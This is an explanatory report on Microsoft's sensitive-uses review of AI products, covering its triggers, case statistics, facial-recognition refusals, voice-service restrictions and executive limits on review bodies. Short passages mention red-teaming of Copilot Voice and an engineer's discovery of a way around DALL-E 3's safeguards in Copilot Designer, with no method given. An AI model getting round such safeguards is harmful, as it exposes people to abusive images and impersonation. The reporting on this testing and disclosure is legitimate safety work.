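The human rights trigger is the hardest to apply consistently. Microsoft notes in the template that AI can affect nearly every internationally recognised human right, so someone reading the trigger literally could report almost any product. Staff evidently read it more narrowly, since they submitted about 450 sensitive uses in the year to June 2026, compared with nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for the separate pre-release review.

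### Restricted and unsupported uses

A restricted use is one that a law or a Microsoft policy already limits. ORA keeps a list of restricted uses and revises it periodically, so a team has to consult it every time it completes or reviews an impact assessment. Microsoft left the list out of the assessment documents it released in 2022. If a use is on the list, the team follows the rule for that use. A sensitive use has no such rule, so someone has to examine the individual case.

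An unsupported use is one that a system was not designed or tested for. Microsoft's impact assessment guide gives the example of software that reads handwriting. Checking signatures is an unsupported use of this software because its makers never tested whether it could tell a genuine signature from a forged one. Teams also classify uses that they advise customers to avoid as unsupported.

These categories can overlap. In the guide's hospital example, refusing treatment because the system predicts a full ward is both an unsupported use and a sensitive one. So if a team could reasonably foresee a harmful use, it can't avoid a review by declaring that use unsupported.

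New laws can add to the list of restricted uses. The European Union's AI Act banned certain practices from February 2025, including social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or personal traits). Microsoft responded by creating new restricted uses and barring customers, in its code of conduct, from using its AI services for social scoring. Reviews can also lead to fixed rules. Microsoft wrote in January 2021 that some cases had produced new "red lines", which presumably saved later reviewers from reopening the same question.

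### Reporting a case

Reporting is mandatory for employees across Microsoft, according to its 2024 transparency report. This includes salespeople discussing a customer's plans and engineers building a product. In 2020, more than 145,000 employees took a course that covered the process. In its guide, Microsoft tells teams to report as early as possible, while the design is still easy to change.

The employee submits the case through a central tool, which routes it to the local Champ. For example, the developers of Copilot for Security, a tool that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks, completed an impact assessment with their Champ's help, realised the product might meet a trigger, and submitted it early in development. The Sensitive Uses team at ORA then confirmed that it qualified.

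Microsoft does not appear to have published the questions on the intake form. The closest public document is the impact assessment template, where a team building the bank's lending system would record the system's purpose, possible harms and known limitations, and the countries where the bank would use it.

The team would also place the system on several scales. One has five levels of human involvement. At the lowest, people only respond to technical alerts, and at the highest, they must approve every result before anything happens. Another has five levels of readiness, from basic research to a complete system already in use for the same purpose. These answers matter a lot to a reviewer, because an untested model that rejects borrowers automatically is much riskier than an established one that advises a loan officer.

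The guide suggests that teams think of harms by taking a hacker's point of view, considering what a non-expert might wrongly assume about the system, and imagining a very negative news story about it.

### Gathering facts and looking for precedents

The Champ investigates the case with ORA and the project team, using a guided process to assess how the system could affect individuals and society. For a sale, the customer and the staff who manage its account may also supply information. The Champ then looks for guidance in similar past cases.

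If a new case closely matches an earlier one, the earlier guidance can settle it. Suppose Microsoft had already reviewed a bank's lending model and required a loan officer to confirm every rejection. The Champ could apply the same condition to a second bank with a similar model. If the second bank also wanted to score applicants on their social media posts, the earlier guidance would not cover this, and experts would need to discuss it.

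Precedents save time and help Microsoft treat similar customers alike. But when a Champ or ORA employee decides that an old case is close enough to a new one, the experts don't review the new one. If that person missed an important difference, they could pass on guidance that suited the earlier customer but is inadequate for the new one. Outsiders can't look for such mistakes because the earlier cases are not public.

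Reviewers also learn about recurring problems from individual cases. In 2023, the Sensitive Uses team noticed that chatbots could produce believable but false statements about people when asked questions outside their intended source material. One example was a chatbot for questions about workplace benefits, which should not answer questions about an employee's performance. The team's remedies included using instructions to limit what the chatbot would discuss and keeping private data separate.

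Three years later, Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers. Cowork refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. This safeguard is what one would expect if reviewers had applied the lesson of the earlier cases, though Microsoft does not link it to them.

### When experts discuss a case

A case goes to experts if it has no suitable precedent or needs more specialised knowledge. In the training material, these experts are Aether's Sensitive Uses working group. Since 2024, Microsoft's transparency reports have instead described a Sensitive Uses Panel for cases with a particularly high impact. The panel is probably the working group's successor, although Microsoft has not explained how the two are related.

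Panel members come from Microsoft's research, policy and engineering organisations and know about subjects such as human rights, social science, privacy and security. ORA's team has a similar mix, including lawyers, data scientists and former product managers. Like Aether's members, they all appear to be company employees. The few cases the panel cannot settle can go to senior executives.

### Possible outcomes

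The review ends with requirements that often go beyond those the Responsible AI Standard sets for every system. Microsoft does not describe a formal certificate of approval, but once the team has met these requirements, the product can presumably continue towards release, subject to any other checks.

The reviewers' requirements can change the technology, the way people work with it, or the scope of the project. Smart Impression, the tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports, went through a review because a false summary could harm a patient. Its developers left it off by default and made radiologists approve each draft before it could enter a medical record. Microsoft says they added these safeguards to satisfy the requirements, though it does not say how many the developers had already planned.

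A review can also restrict who may buy a product and what they may do with it. Horvitz gave the example of Custom Neural Voice, which can imitate a person's voice from a small number of recordings, so it could help fraudsters. After the review, customers had to apply for access and commit to using it in line with Microsoft's principles. Such conditions still apply after the sale, but Microsoft has to detect any violations.

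Finally, Microsoft can refuse to build or deploy an application. It wrote in 2021 that it had done so in some cases because it was not confident it could uphold its principles. The training material uses softer wording and refers to advising teams not to proceed.

The conditions are firmer than this advice on paper, because the 2022 Standard obliges a team to follow any requirements that result from a review, according to Microsoft. A company representative described the process in stronger terms to Canadian members of parliament, saying that the governance team meets to review "whether we can move forward", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. A review can therefore address whether to build or sell a system at all, as well as how to make it safer.

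### A worked example: facial recognition for police and prisons

Besides the traffic stops, the law enforcement agency in Microsoft's training material wanted facial recognition to speed up check-in at prisons and to verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses through the central tool.

After assessing the risks with the account teams and the customer, the Champ and ORA decided that each use involved at least one trigger and sent all three to Aether's working group. Microsoft does not specify which triggers applied. The wrongful arrests Microsoft feared at the roadside would affect a person's legal position and human rights. The prison uses involved people in custody, so they also related to legal status and personal freedom.

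The working group made a separate decision about each use:

| Proposed use | Decision | Reasons or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying drivers at traffic stops | Microsoft would not support it | The technology and the wider environment were not mature enough to prevent serious harm from errors |
| Checking people in at prisons | Microsoft could support a proof of concept | People had to keep appropriate control, and the customer and Microsoft had to exchange feedback |
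| Verifying prisoners moving around the facility | Microsoft could support a proof of concept | The same conditions |

For both prison uses, the customer also had to train the staff who worked with the system and consult Microsoft again before using it for anything else. The group had agreed only to a proof of concept, or trial version, not a full rollout.

On the traffic stops, Microsoft cites research showing that facial recognition is more likely to misidentify women and members of minorities, and warns that police could therefore detain them disproportionately. It also says that people are hard to identify in uncontrolled surroundings. The group probably treated the indoor uses differently because a prison can control its lighting and camera positions and already knows who its prisoners are.

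Microsoft first describes the traffic-stop proposal as checking drivers' identities, then as looking for "persons of interest", so it is unclear which the agency wanted. Checking a driver against the photograph on a licence takes one comparison, whereas looking for wanted people means comparing the driver with everyone on a list. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different faces once in 10,000 comparisons. With a list of 5,000 people, it would wrongly flag about 39% of drivers who were not on the list. The group's refusal is easy to understand if the agency wanted this kind of search, but less so if it wanted only the licence check.

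Reviewers reached different answers for the same software and the same agency, which is good evidence that they can look beyond the technology and the customer. The example is weaker evidence about the prisons, because Microsoft does not mention whether the agency ever built the system, how accurate it was, or whether prisoners could refuse to take part. The published reasoning is mostly about mistakes, but a system that identified every prisoner correctly would still raise questions about privacy.

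### How many cases there are

Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. It does not publish a figure for every year, but readers can roughly estimate the missing figures from the totals it has released.

| Period | Cases | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2021 | Over 200 | 130 |
| Rest of 2021 and 2022 | About 400, by subtraction | 200 |
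| 2023 | 300 | 300 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | About 550, by subtraction | 370 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 450 | 450 |

The subtractions are accurate only if the total of 900 in the 2024 report runs to the end of 2023. If it also includes the first months of 2024, the estimate for 2021 and 2022 is too high and the estimate for 2024 and 2025 is too low. In either case, the yearly rate rises to more than three times its starting level. The totals exclude anything Aether's working group handled between 2017 and mid-2019.

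The subject matter has also changed. Sensitive uses cases increased from March 2020, as more teams and customers turned to AI to deal with Covid-19. Generative AI accounted for nearly 70 per cent of cases in 2023 and 77 per cent in 2024. The 2025 report's account of the programme gives the 2024 percentage but not the number of cases.

More cases in 2024 came from healthcare and life sciences than from any other field, and these often met two triggers. A tool that detects an illness, for example, can affect a patient's access to treatment and cause injury if it is wrong. Scientific research also grew as a source of cases. Reviewers of tools like Microsoft's MatterGen, which designs new materials, consider how someone could misuse the results, even if the tool has no obvious connection to anyone's legal rights or safety.

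In the latest year, more than 30 per cent of cases involved AI agents, software that operates a computer, or other systems with some autonomy. Nearly 30 per cent, or roughly 135 cases, involved systems built for particular customers. About 28 of those were in healthcare and life sciences, and 13 or 14 were in financial services, the category that would include the imaginary bank's lending system.

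The most important missing figure is the number of refusals. Microsoft does not break down any of its totals by outcome, so readers cannot tell how many projects it refused or allowed with conditions, or how many teams withdrew. It also does not report how many submissions failed to meet a trigger, how many reached the panel, or how long a review took.

A refusal count would be hard to interpret on its own. If Microsoft had refused only five of the 450 cases, for example, the reviewers might be reluctant to say no, or employees might have learned to drop bad ideas before submitting them. Figures for withdrawals and major changes would help distinguish these explanations. Without any of these numbers, the growth in cases is evidence that more people use the process, but not that it stops more harmful projects.

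### Where the procedure can fail

The procedure depends on employees to report their own projects. A salesperson who reports a deal risks delaying or losing it, and may never be questioned for keeping quiet. Compulsory training and the Champs reduce this danger, and every team that builds an AI system has to answer the trigger questions in its impact assessment. The procedure is probably weaker when a customer buys an existing product for a new use, because nobody may be writing a new assessment. The roughly 135 custom cases show that some customer-facing staff do report, but they would be more reassuring if Microsoft also published how many such deals it had signed.

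Microsoft searched more actively for practices the EU banned. It sent its engineering teams questions designed to identify any system already on the market that might fall under the ban, and experts followed up on unclear answers. The questions are now part of the company's central workflow tool. An engineer could still answer wrongly, but a team that had not answered would be easy to find.

Another weakness is that the triggers are defined by use. This works well for a lending model, which has one main purpose, but a platform can have thousands of uses. Microsoft's guide tells the makers of a platform technology to list one or a few example uses to help them think about its effects. For a system that identifies faces, the guide's examples are opening office doors and giving visitors a personalised welcome in a bank or hotel lobby. A police force could want to use the same technology for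 something far more dangerous. If it built the application itself and never discussed its plans with Microsoft, Microsoft's employees might not know there was a case to report.

Reviewers now seem to consider what a system can do as well as what it is for. Microsoft writes that Copilot Cowork qualified for a review because of its agentic capabilities, meaning it can carry out tasks by itself. It gave a similar reason for reviewing the voice feature of its Copilot chatbot in 2024, arguing that audio brought new risks. Neither reason is one of the three triggers, and Microsoft does not say which trigger either product met. This flexibility helps ORA identify general-purpose products, including chatbots, that don't fit the triggers neatly. It also makes the decision to review them depend more on what ORA's staff consider new or risky at the time.

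Microsoft also keeps the findings confidential, apart from the examples it chooses to publish. The products in its recent transparency reports, such as Smart Impression and Copilot Cowork, all reached users. The accounts focus on the safeguards that worked and leave out any disagreements among reviewers or requests that a product team rejected. Microsoft has legitimate reasons to protect a customer's plans and to avoid disclosing security weaknesses, but it could publish the number of refusals each year without revealing either.

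## Which sales and features did the reviews block or change?

In the best-documented refusal, Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted to use facial recognition on patrol, and later attributed the decision to a sensitive uses review. Microsoft also says reviews led to restrictions on a synthetic voice service and safeguards in some newer products. Its executives have described other refusals without saying whether Aether or ORA took part. Nearly all of this information comes from Microsoft, which has not named the customers it turned away.

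| Case | Outcome | Documented role of the review bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed sales, by April 2018 | Microsoft refused some and limited others | Aether reviewed them, according to its chairman |
| Facial recognition for California police patrols | Refused | Microsoft credits a sensitive uses review |
| Facial recognition across a capital city in an unfree country | Refused | None |
| Facial recognition in an American prison | Accepted | None, unless this is the prison case in Microsoft's training material |
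| Facial recognition for the US Drug Enforcement Administration | The agency apparently did not buy it | None |
| Custom Neural Voice | Released with restrictions | Several sensitive uses reviews |
| Azure facial recognition, 2022 | Restricted to approved customers and uses | Indirect: the voice restrictions were the model |
| Guessing emotion, age and gender from faces, 2022 | Retired from the face service | The Responsible AI Standard |
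| Smart Impression and Copilot Voice | Released with safeguards | Sensitive uses reviews |
| Cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft disabled them | None |

### Horvitz's claim about lost sales

In April 2018, Horvitz told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University that Aether "has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off", GeekWire reported. He said that in other sales Microsoft had set written limits on how the technology could be used, including one that ruled out facial recognition.

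When GeekWire asked about Horvitz's remark, Microsoft replied with a general statement of Aether's purpose and no details of customers or sales. Horvitz may have meant that Microsoft turned away prospective customers, or that it stopped selling to existing ones. Ending a contract is usually harder than turning away a new customer, because the company loses revenue it already counts on and may face a dispute. The refusals Microsoft has described since then were of new requests. Without more detail, the remark is evidence that Aether's advice could stop a deal, but not that the committee could take a product away from an existing customer.

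Horvitz gave no number or value for the lost sales. He said the committee's recommendations went to senior leadership, so executives presumably made the final decision on the largest sales. His website now has a milder version of the claim, that reviews led the company to decline or limit specific customer engagements.

Smith supported the general point three months later, writing in a July 2018 post that Microsoft had turned down some requests for facial recognition where it saw greater risks to human rights. He didn't mention Aether in the passage that ID Tech Wire quoted.

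### Police patrols, a prison and a capital city

Smith gave examples at a Stanford University conference in April 2019, which Claims Journal covered. In one, a California law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras so that they could check the face of anyone they pulled over against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that this would lead police to hold innocent women and members of minorities disproportionately often, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white people and men. It told the agency that the technology was not the answer.

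Microsoft had also declined to put facial recognition on cameras covering the capital city of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated not free. Smith said the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly. But the company agreed to supply facial recognition to an American prison, because it thought the environment was limited and the technology would improve safety there.

Microsoft had different reasons for the two refusals. Smith described the objection to the police patrols as mainly about errors, which better training data could in principle reduce enough to overcome the objection. In the capital city, greater accuracy would have made things worse, because it would help a government identify people who attended a protest.

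Smith presented all three decisions as part of a commitment to human rights. Only the California refusal has a clear documented link to the review. In its 2021 post on Adobe's blog, Microsoft wrote that the sensitive uses process had helped it determine that the police use was "premature", and that it turned down the deal as a result. Microsoft's May 2023 policy paper *Governing AI* repeats this. Neither account identifies who made the final decision.

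The refusal probably dates from Aether's time. According to the 2021 post, the same review helped persuade Microsoft that facial recognition needed new laws, and the company called for such laws in 2018, a year before ORA existed. This makes the refusal the best single piece of evidence that Aether's advice affected a sale. *Governing AI* counts more than 600 reviews between July 2019 and May 2023, but the refusal it uses to illustrate the process happened before then.

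There may be even fewer separate cases than there seem to be. The unnamed agency in Microsoft's training material also wanted facial recognition at traffic stops and in prisons, and Microsoft also called the first use premature and agreed to a trial of the second. If this was the California agency, the police refusal and the prison sale that Smith described may have involved the same customer. The agency would also have wanted to search a list of suspects at the roadside, not just check a driver against a licence.

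Some details don't fit this reading. Microsoft's later accounts refer to a local police department, which would be unlikely to run a prison. The training material also gives roles to ORA and a Responsible AI Champ, neither of which existed in 2018. The endings differ slightly too. Microsoft "turned down the deal" in California, but in the training material it explained its concerns and the customer decided not to go ahead with the traffic stops. Microsoft may have retold an old case using its newer procedure, or it may have received two similar requests.

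Smith had a reason to publicise these decisions, because he was campaigning for regulation. At Stanford he warned that without it, AI companies would face a "race to the bottom". The lost sales were good evidence that restraint was costing Microsoft money. A spokesman declined to name the customers, so reporters couldn't ask them whether Microsoft had really refused or whether the deals had been likely to go ahead.

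The California decision matches a rule that Microsoft adopted later. In May 2024, its terms for the Azure OpenAI service, through which customers use OpenAI's models, barred police anywhere in the world from using it for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings. Biometric Update reported that this includes body-worn and dashboard cameras, the equipment at issue in California. The terms barred US police from using the service for any facial recognition. Outsiders can check these written terms more easily than the anonymous California refusal, but Microsoft has not said that a sensitive uses review produced them.

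### The Drug Enforcement Administration emails

While Microsoft was turning down some police work, it was offering the same kind of technology to the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), according to emails that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, obtained by suing the DEA and the FBI. These emails are unusual because they come from the customer's side.

The ACLU of Massachusetts (2020) published the emails with most names redacted. They run from September 2017 to December 2018 and begin with the DEA's chief technology officer inviting colleagues to meet a Microsoft team and planning a pilot project. On 1 November 2017, Microsoft demonstrated translation, transcription, video analysis and facial recognition at its office in Reston, Virginia. The same day, a Microsoft employee sent the visitors a list of what they had seen. The entry for the face service included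 the ability to "develop a face database". The employee also asked how to take the next step on a prototype.

According to the ACLU's *Emails Show Microsoft Tried to Sell Face Recognition System*, Microsoft marketed facial recognition aggressively to the DEA, and the agency piloted it. The emails support the claim of a pilot fairly well, since a message from November 2018 mentions a recent proof of concept that included facial recognition. They are less clear about how hard Microsoft pushed facial recognition in particular. After a workshop, one DEA employee was especially interested in a tool that hides faces in video, and Microsoft's follow-up message also proposed piloting that tool.

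The November 2018 email sounds more like it came from a DEA contractor or employee who specialised in Microsoft products than from Microsoft itself. The writer, whose title was "Sr. Microsoft SME" (subject-matter expert), refers to "our cloud environment" and to working with Microsoft's AI team. BuzzFeed News treated the email as a further pitch from Microsoft, which would mean the company was still pitching four months after Smith had called for regulation. A follow-up message included an offer to bring in Microsoft experts, so the company was apparently still willing to help, but the email is weak evidence that its salespeople were still initiating contact.

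The DEA does not appear to have bought the technology, but the emails contain no sign that Microsoft withdrew. The ACLU attributes the outcome partly to the agency's worries about criticism of the FBI's use of facial recognition. DEA lawyers discussed that criticism in December 2018 and told each other that they believed the agency was not using facial recognition. There was also a practical obstacle, as an employee looking into voice recognition had tried some of Microsoft's tools and given up because they were meant for companies building websites.

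They also contain no reference to Aether or an ethics review. A review may still have taken place, since Microsoft would have had little reason to tell the DEA about it. The November 2017 workshop may have come too early for one, because *Governing AI* dates the start of the sensitive uses programme to 2018. Reviewers might also reasonably have waited for a contract. But the DEA makes arrests, so identifying people for it could clearly affect their legal position. By late 2018 the DEA had tested the technology, and Microsoft has not shown that anyone reviewed the project.

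The emails are consistent with the refusals that Horvitz and Smith described, because Microsoft could refuse to sell software for roadside searches in California and still offer it to another agency. But they show that Aether had not brought about a general ban on sales to law enforcement.

Microsoft came closer to such a ban in June 2020, when Smith promised not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". Amazon and IBM had announced their own limits shortly before. Six days after Smith's promise, the ACLU published the emails, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *ACLU Report Pokes Holes in Microsoft's Facial Recognition Stance*. Microsoft would not say whether the promise covered federal agencies such as the DEA. The timing suggests that Microsoft was responding to its competitors and to that summer's protests over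 police violence. None of these accounts credits Aether or ORA with the decision.

Outside the United States, Microsoft continued to decide case by case. A company representative told Canadian members of parliament that Microsoft made facial recognition available for law enforcement and security, but required a sensitive uses review if a deployment met one of the criteria for one, according to openparliament.ca.

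### Restrictions on voice and face services

The clearest change to a product was to Custom Neural Voice, a service that imitates a person's voice. It went through several sensitive uses reviews as Microsoft made it more widely available. Microsoft required customers to apply for access, introduced a way for speakers to give consent, and added technical checks to help ensure that speakers take an active part in creating the synthetic voice. These measures should make it much harder to copy a politician's voice, for example, from a recording alone.

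Microsoft could still sell its synthetic voice product after the reviews. The telephone company AT&T used it to let shoppers talk to Bugs Bunny, and the insurer Progressive used it for Flo, the character in its advertisements. People at risk of losing their voice can use it to preserve a synthetic version. This is a good outcome for a review of a technology with both good and bad uses, though Microsoft has not published how many applications it rejects or how often customers break the rules.

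Microsoft then turned these controls into a general Limited Access policy for its more sensitive AI services, which *Governing AI* describes as an outcome of the sensitive uses process. Customers must disclose their planned use, and it has to fit one that Microsoft has already defined as acceptable. The policy probably affects more customers than any individual refusal, because it applies to everyone who wants one of these services.

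In June 2022 Microsoft announced similar controls for facial recognition. After a transition period for existing customers, it would offer the service only to customers and partners it manages directly, and only for approved purposes. Companies such as Uber could still use it to verify identity documents, according to Popular Science's *Why Microsoft is rolling back its AI-powered facial analysis tech*.

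In the same announcement, Microsoft said it would retire the Azure Face features that inferred people's emotions, gender or age from their faces, or described their smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. The features became unavailable to new users that week, and existing users were to lose them within the year. Microsoft gave three reasons for dropping emotion recognition: scientists disagree about what emotions are, inferences from one population or region may not hold in another, and the technology raises particular privacy concerns.

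Microsoft attributed this decision on emotion recognition to the Responsible AI Standard, the Office of Responsible AI's rulebook, and not to a sensitive uses review. The Standard requires teams to show that a system is fit for purpose, meaning that it is a valid solution to the problem it is supposed to solve. Teams would have trouble showing this for software meant to detect anger from a face if researchers can't agree on what anger looks like. The sensitive uses process separately gives guidance on high-impact systems that infer emotions by any method. Microsoft promised only not to offer "open-ended" access to emotion recognition, which left room for more controlled uses.

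According to GeekWire's report of Horvitz's speech, Microsoft was already providing emotion recognition to customers in April 2018, and one of the DEA emails from that November lists age and gender among the attributes the face software could identify. The features therefore stayed on sale for at least four years while Aether, and then ORA, reviewed sensitive uses. Meanwhile, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that commercial systems, including Microsoft's, were worse at classifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. The highest error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.7 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

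A likely explanation is that case-by-case review is poorly suited to old features. Employees report new projects or unusual sales, but they have no obvious occasion to report a feature that customers have been using for years. The 2022 Standard gave Microsoft a reason to check the whole face service against a fixed set of requirements.

In March 2020, an academic study found that speech-to-text software across the industry, including Microsoft's, made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft's own process had not yet dealt with the problem. The company admitted that its tests before release had not covered enough regional and social variation in speech. It hired a sociolinguist, worked to collect more varied recordings and wrote what it had learned into the Standard.

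### The Israeli military services

Journalists, not reviewers, also prompted Microsoft's best-known withdrawal of services from an existing customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process intercepted phone calls. Every day the unit was collecting a vast number of calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

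On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. It had therefore disabled certain services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith based the decision on Microsoft's terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company's lawyers directed the investigation, and an outside law firm, Covington & Burling, did much of the work. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* does not mention ORA or the sensitive uses review.

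It is harder to tell whether the review should have caught this earlier. Storing recordings is not in itself a use of AI, so the contract may never have reached ORA. The unit's AI services may have required review, since using them to process private conversations could threaten the human right to privacy. Microsoft has not said whether anyone submitted them. In its summary, it promised to improve its checks before signing national security contracts, reconsider when a customer needs extra scrutiny and clarify how employees should escalate concerns. These reforms are sensible, and promising them amounts to admitting that the existing checks were not good enough, whichever team ran them.

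The case also exposes a weakness in the written limits that Horvitz cited in 2018. Microsoft had a rule against mass surveillance, but it does not look at its customers' content when it investigates them. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get itself. A contract condition gives Microsoft grounds to act once it learns of a violation, but it may have to learn of it from someone else. Even then its power is limited, since the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor, according to press reports cited in the summary.

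### Changes to new products

Most of the known cases concern either a particular customer's plans or a service that Microsoft already sold, partly because the triggers are easier to apply to one customer's plan than to a general product. Microsoft may also be more willing to publish these cases. It can describe a police deal without naming the customer or embarrassing a product team, but an account of a cancelled product would reveal the company's plans and internal disagreements.

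The exceptions are recent. Reviewers' requirements shaped the radiology tool Smart Impression before its release. A more prominent example is Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to Microsoft's consumer chatbot and was part of the chatbot's October 2024 relaunch. ORA's sensitive uses team organised attacks by internal and external testers on both the application and GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind it. The team then worked with the developers to measure the risks the testers found, including the risk that the chatbot would imitate a real person's voice. According to Microsoft, the developers added a mechanism that blocks speech if it differs too much from the voices users can choose.

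The developers added this substantial safeguard to a flagship product before launch. But Microsoft doesn't say whether the review delayed Copilot Voice or removed anything the developers wanted to include. All the refusals Microsoft has described in any detail were of customers who wanted facial recognition.

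## Could any of these bodies stop a product launch?

These bodies probably could not stop a launch that Microsoft's top executives wanted. None of the company's main published documents gives Aether or ORA a general right to veto a launch. ORA can set conditions for a sensitive use, and a team that cannot meet them should not release its product. But executives make the final decision in the most important cases. In two well-documented disputes over image generators, employees who raised concerns say they did not get the changes they asked for.

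### Who has the right to decide

In its training material, Microsoft calls the Senior Leadership Team "the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel, and significant" AI matters. The table combines this description with information from the 2022 Responsible AI Standard and Microsoft's later reports.

| Who | Formal power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aether | Advises executives, ORA and product teams | Nobody has to follow the advice |
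| Responsible AI Champs | Advise colleagues and refer cases | They have no power to enforce the rules |
| Reviewers of an impact assessment | Approve it before development starts | Each part of the company chooses its own reviewers |
| ORA | Writes the rules and sets extra requirements for sensitive uses | Executives decide the most significant cases |
| Responsible AI Council | Oversees the programme and gives strategic guidance | Microsoft does not describe it voting on individual launches |
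| Senior Leadership Team | Makes the final decision in the most significant cases | Its members also set the company's commercial goals |
| Board committee | Receives reports and gives guidance | It does not appear to approve individual products |

In an article about its IT division, Microsoft compares ORA to a compass and describes the council as having "its hands on the steering wheel". This description fits the formal rules fairly well.

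The Standard's rules on approvals and conditions come closest to a veto. A reviewer can stop a project before development starts by refusing to approve its impact assessment, and teams must meet the conditions set by a sensitive uses review. For example, reviewers might require a loan officer to confirm every rejection by a bank's lending system, while the bank insists on automatic rejections. A team that obeys the Standard could not go ahead, so ORA would in effect have blocked the deal. The Standard does not specify what happens if the team's vice president takes the dispute to the Senior Leadership Team, which could presumably overrule ORA.

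Poor test results are less of an obstacle. If people can't interpret a system's results well enough to make decisions with them, Microsoft requires a plan to manage the gap "until it can be closed", as it does for failures of human oversight. The wording seems to allow a release in the meantime. If evidence emerges that a system is not fit for one of its intended uses, the team can fix the problem, discontinue the system, or stop promoting that use and warn its customers. The requirement doesn't give ORA the power to choose among these options.

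Microsoft's firmest promise to stop a launch is in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the policy for its most capable models. A model that poses a high or critical risk needs safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or low. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. But the framework covers only five dangers: weapons capable of mass casualties, major cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of human control, and manipulation of people on a large scale. It would not cover an image generator that produces sexualised pictures or a chatbot that insults its users.

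The refusals Microsoft has publicised are weak evidence that these bodies could stop a launch. Biometric Update described Microsoft as vetoing a California police department's request for facial recognition, but Microsoft lost only one customer's business by refusing, whereas stopping a major product would upset the plans of the executives who have the final say.

### The closure of the Ethics and Society team

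The best evidence of how those executives balanced caution against speed is their treatment of the Ethics and Society team, which belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation and was separate from both Aether and ORA. Its job was to help designers apply ORA's rules to particular products. One former member said people would read ORA's principles and not know how they applied. The team created Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harms a product could cause.

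According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, Ethics and Society had roughly 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision to the team in a meeting. In a recording obtained by Platformer, he said the pressure from Scott and Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models and their successors to customers quickly.

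An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, arguing that Microsoft's negative effects on society had been significant. Montgomery refused, because the pressures would remain the same, but assured the team that it was "evolving", not going away, and that more of its work would move into the product groups. Most members transferred to other jobs in the company. On 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned in a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, as part of 10,000 layoffs.

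Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people in ORA and its product teams who were accountable for putting its AI principles into practice, and that its overall investment in the work was still growing. Platformer confirmed that ORA remained active and counted three groups at Microsoft still working on the risks of AI. Meyer (2023) suggested in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that the company must have asked itself whether it could focus too much on AI ethics. The recording supports a narrower explanation, because in the remarks Platformer published, Montgomery made clear that speed mattered more than the team's work, though he did not dismiss that work.

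The recording is strong evidence of what Montgomery told the team, but weaker evidence of what Scott and Nadella had told Montgomery. If Montgomery's account was accurate, the pressure to ship came from people at the top of the AI governance structure. Nadella leads the Senior Leadership Team, and Scott co-chairs the Responsible AI Council. A reviewer who wanted to delay a product based on OpenAI's models might have had to persuade one or both of them. They also had a lot to gain from moving quickly. When Microsoft relaunched Bing with AI, it told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

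One of the team's last projects concerned Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written prompts. In 2022 the team warned in a memo that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost impossible to distinguish from the artist's own work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name.

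Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither idea before launching the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes. In that case, the team influenced the product but couldn't require the remedies it preferred.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

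Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tried to have Copilot Designer withdrawn after its launch. The product was another image generator based on an OpenAI model, DALL-E 3. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Jones began testing it in November 2023. He was doing personal research and soon found a weakness that let users get around some of the model's safeguards.

Most of what is known about the dispute comes from *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), a letter to the board committee that oversees responsible AI. The letter's attachments include Jones's earlier letters and an internal post.

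| Date | What Jones did | Response, according to Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Early December 2023 | Reported the weakness to Microsoft | Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI himself |
| 14 December 2023 | Published a letter urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 | Microsoft's legal department demanded, through his manager, that he delete it |
| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general | He later met staff of a Senate committee |
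| 14 February 2024 | Called for Copilot Designer's temporary removal in an internal post | The post received over 70,000 views, but the tool stayed available |
| 6 March 2024 | Wrote to the board committee and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers | The letters predate any response |

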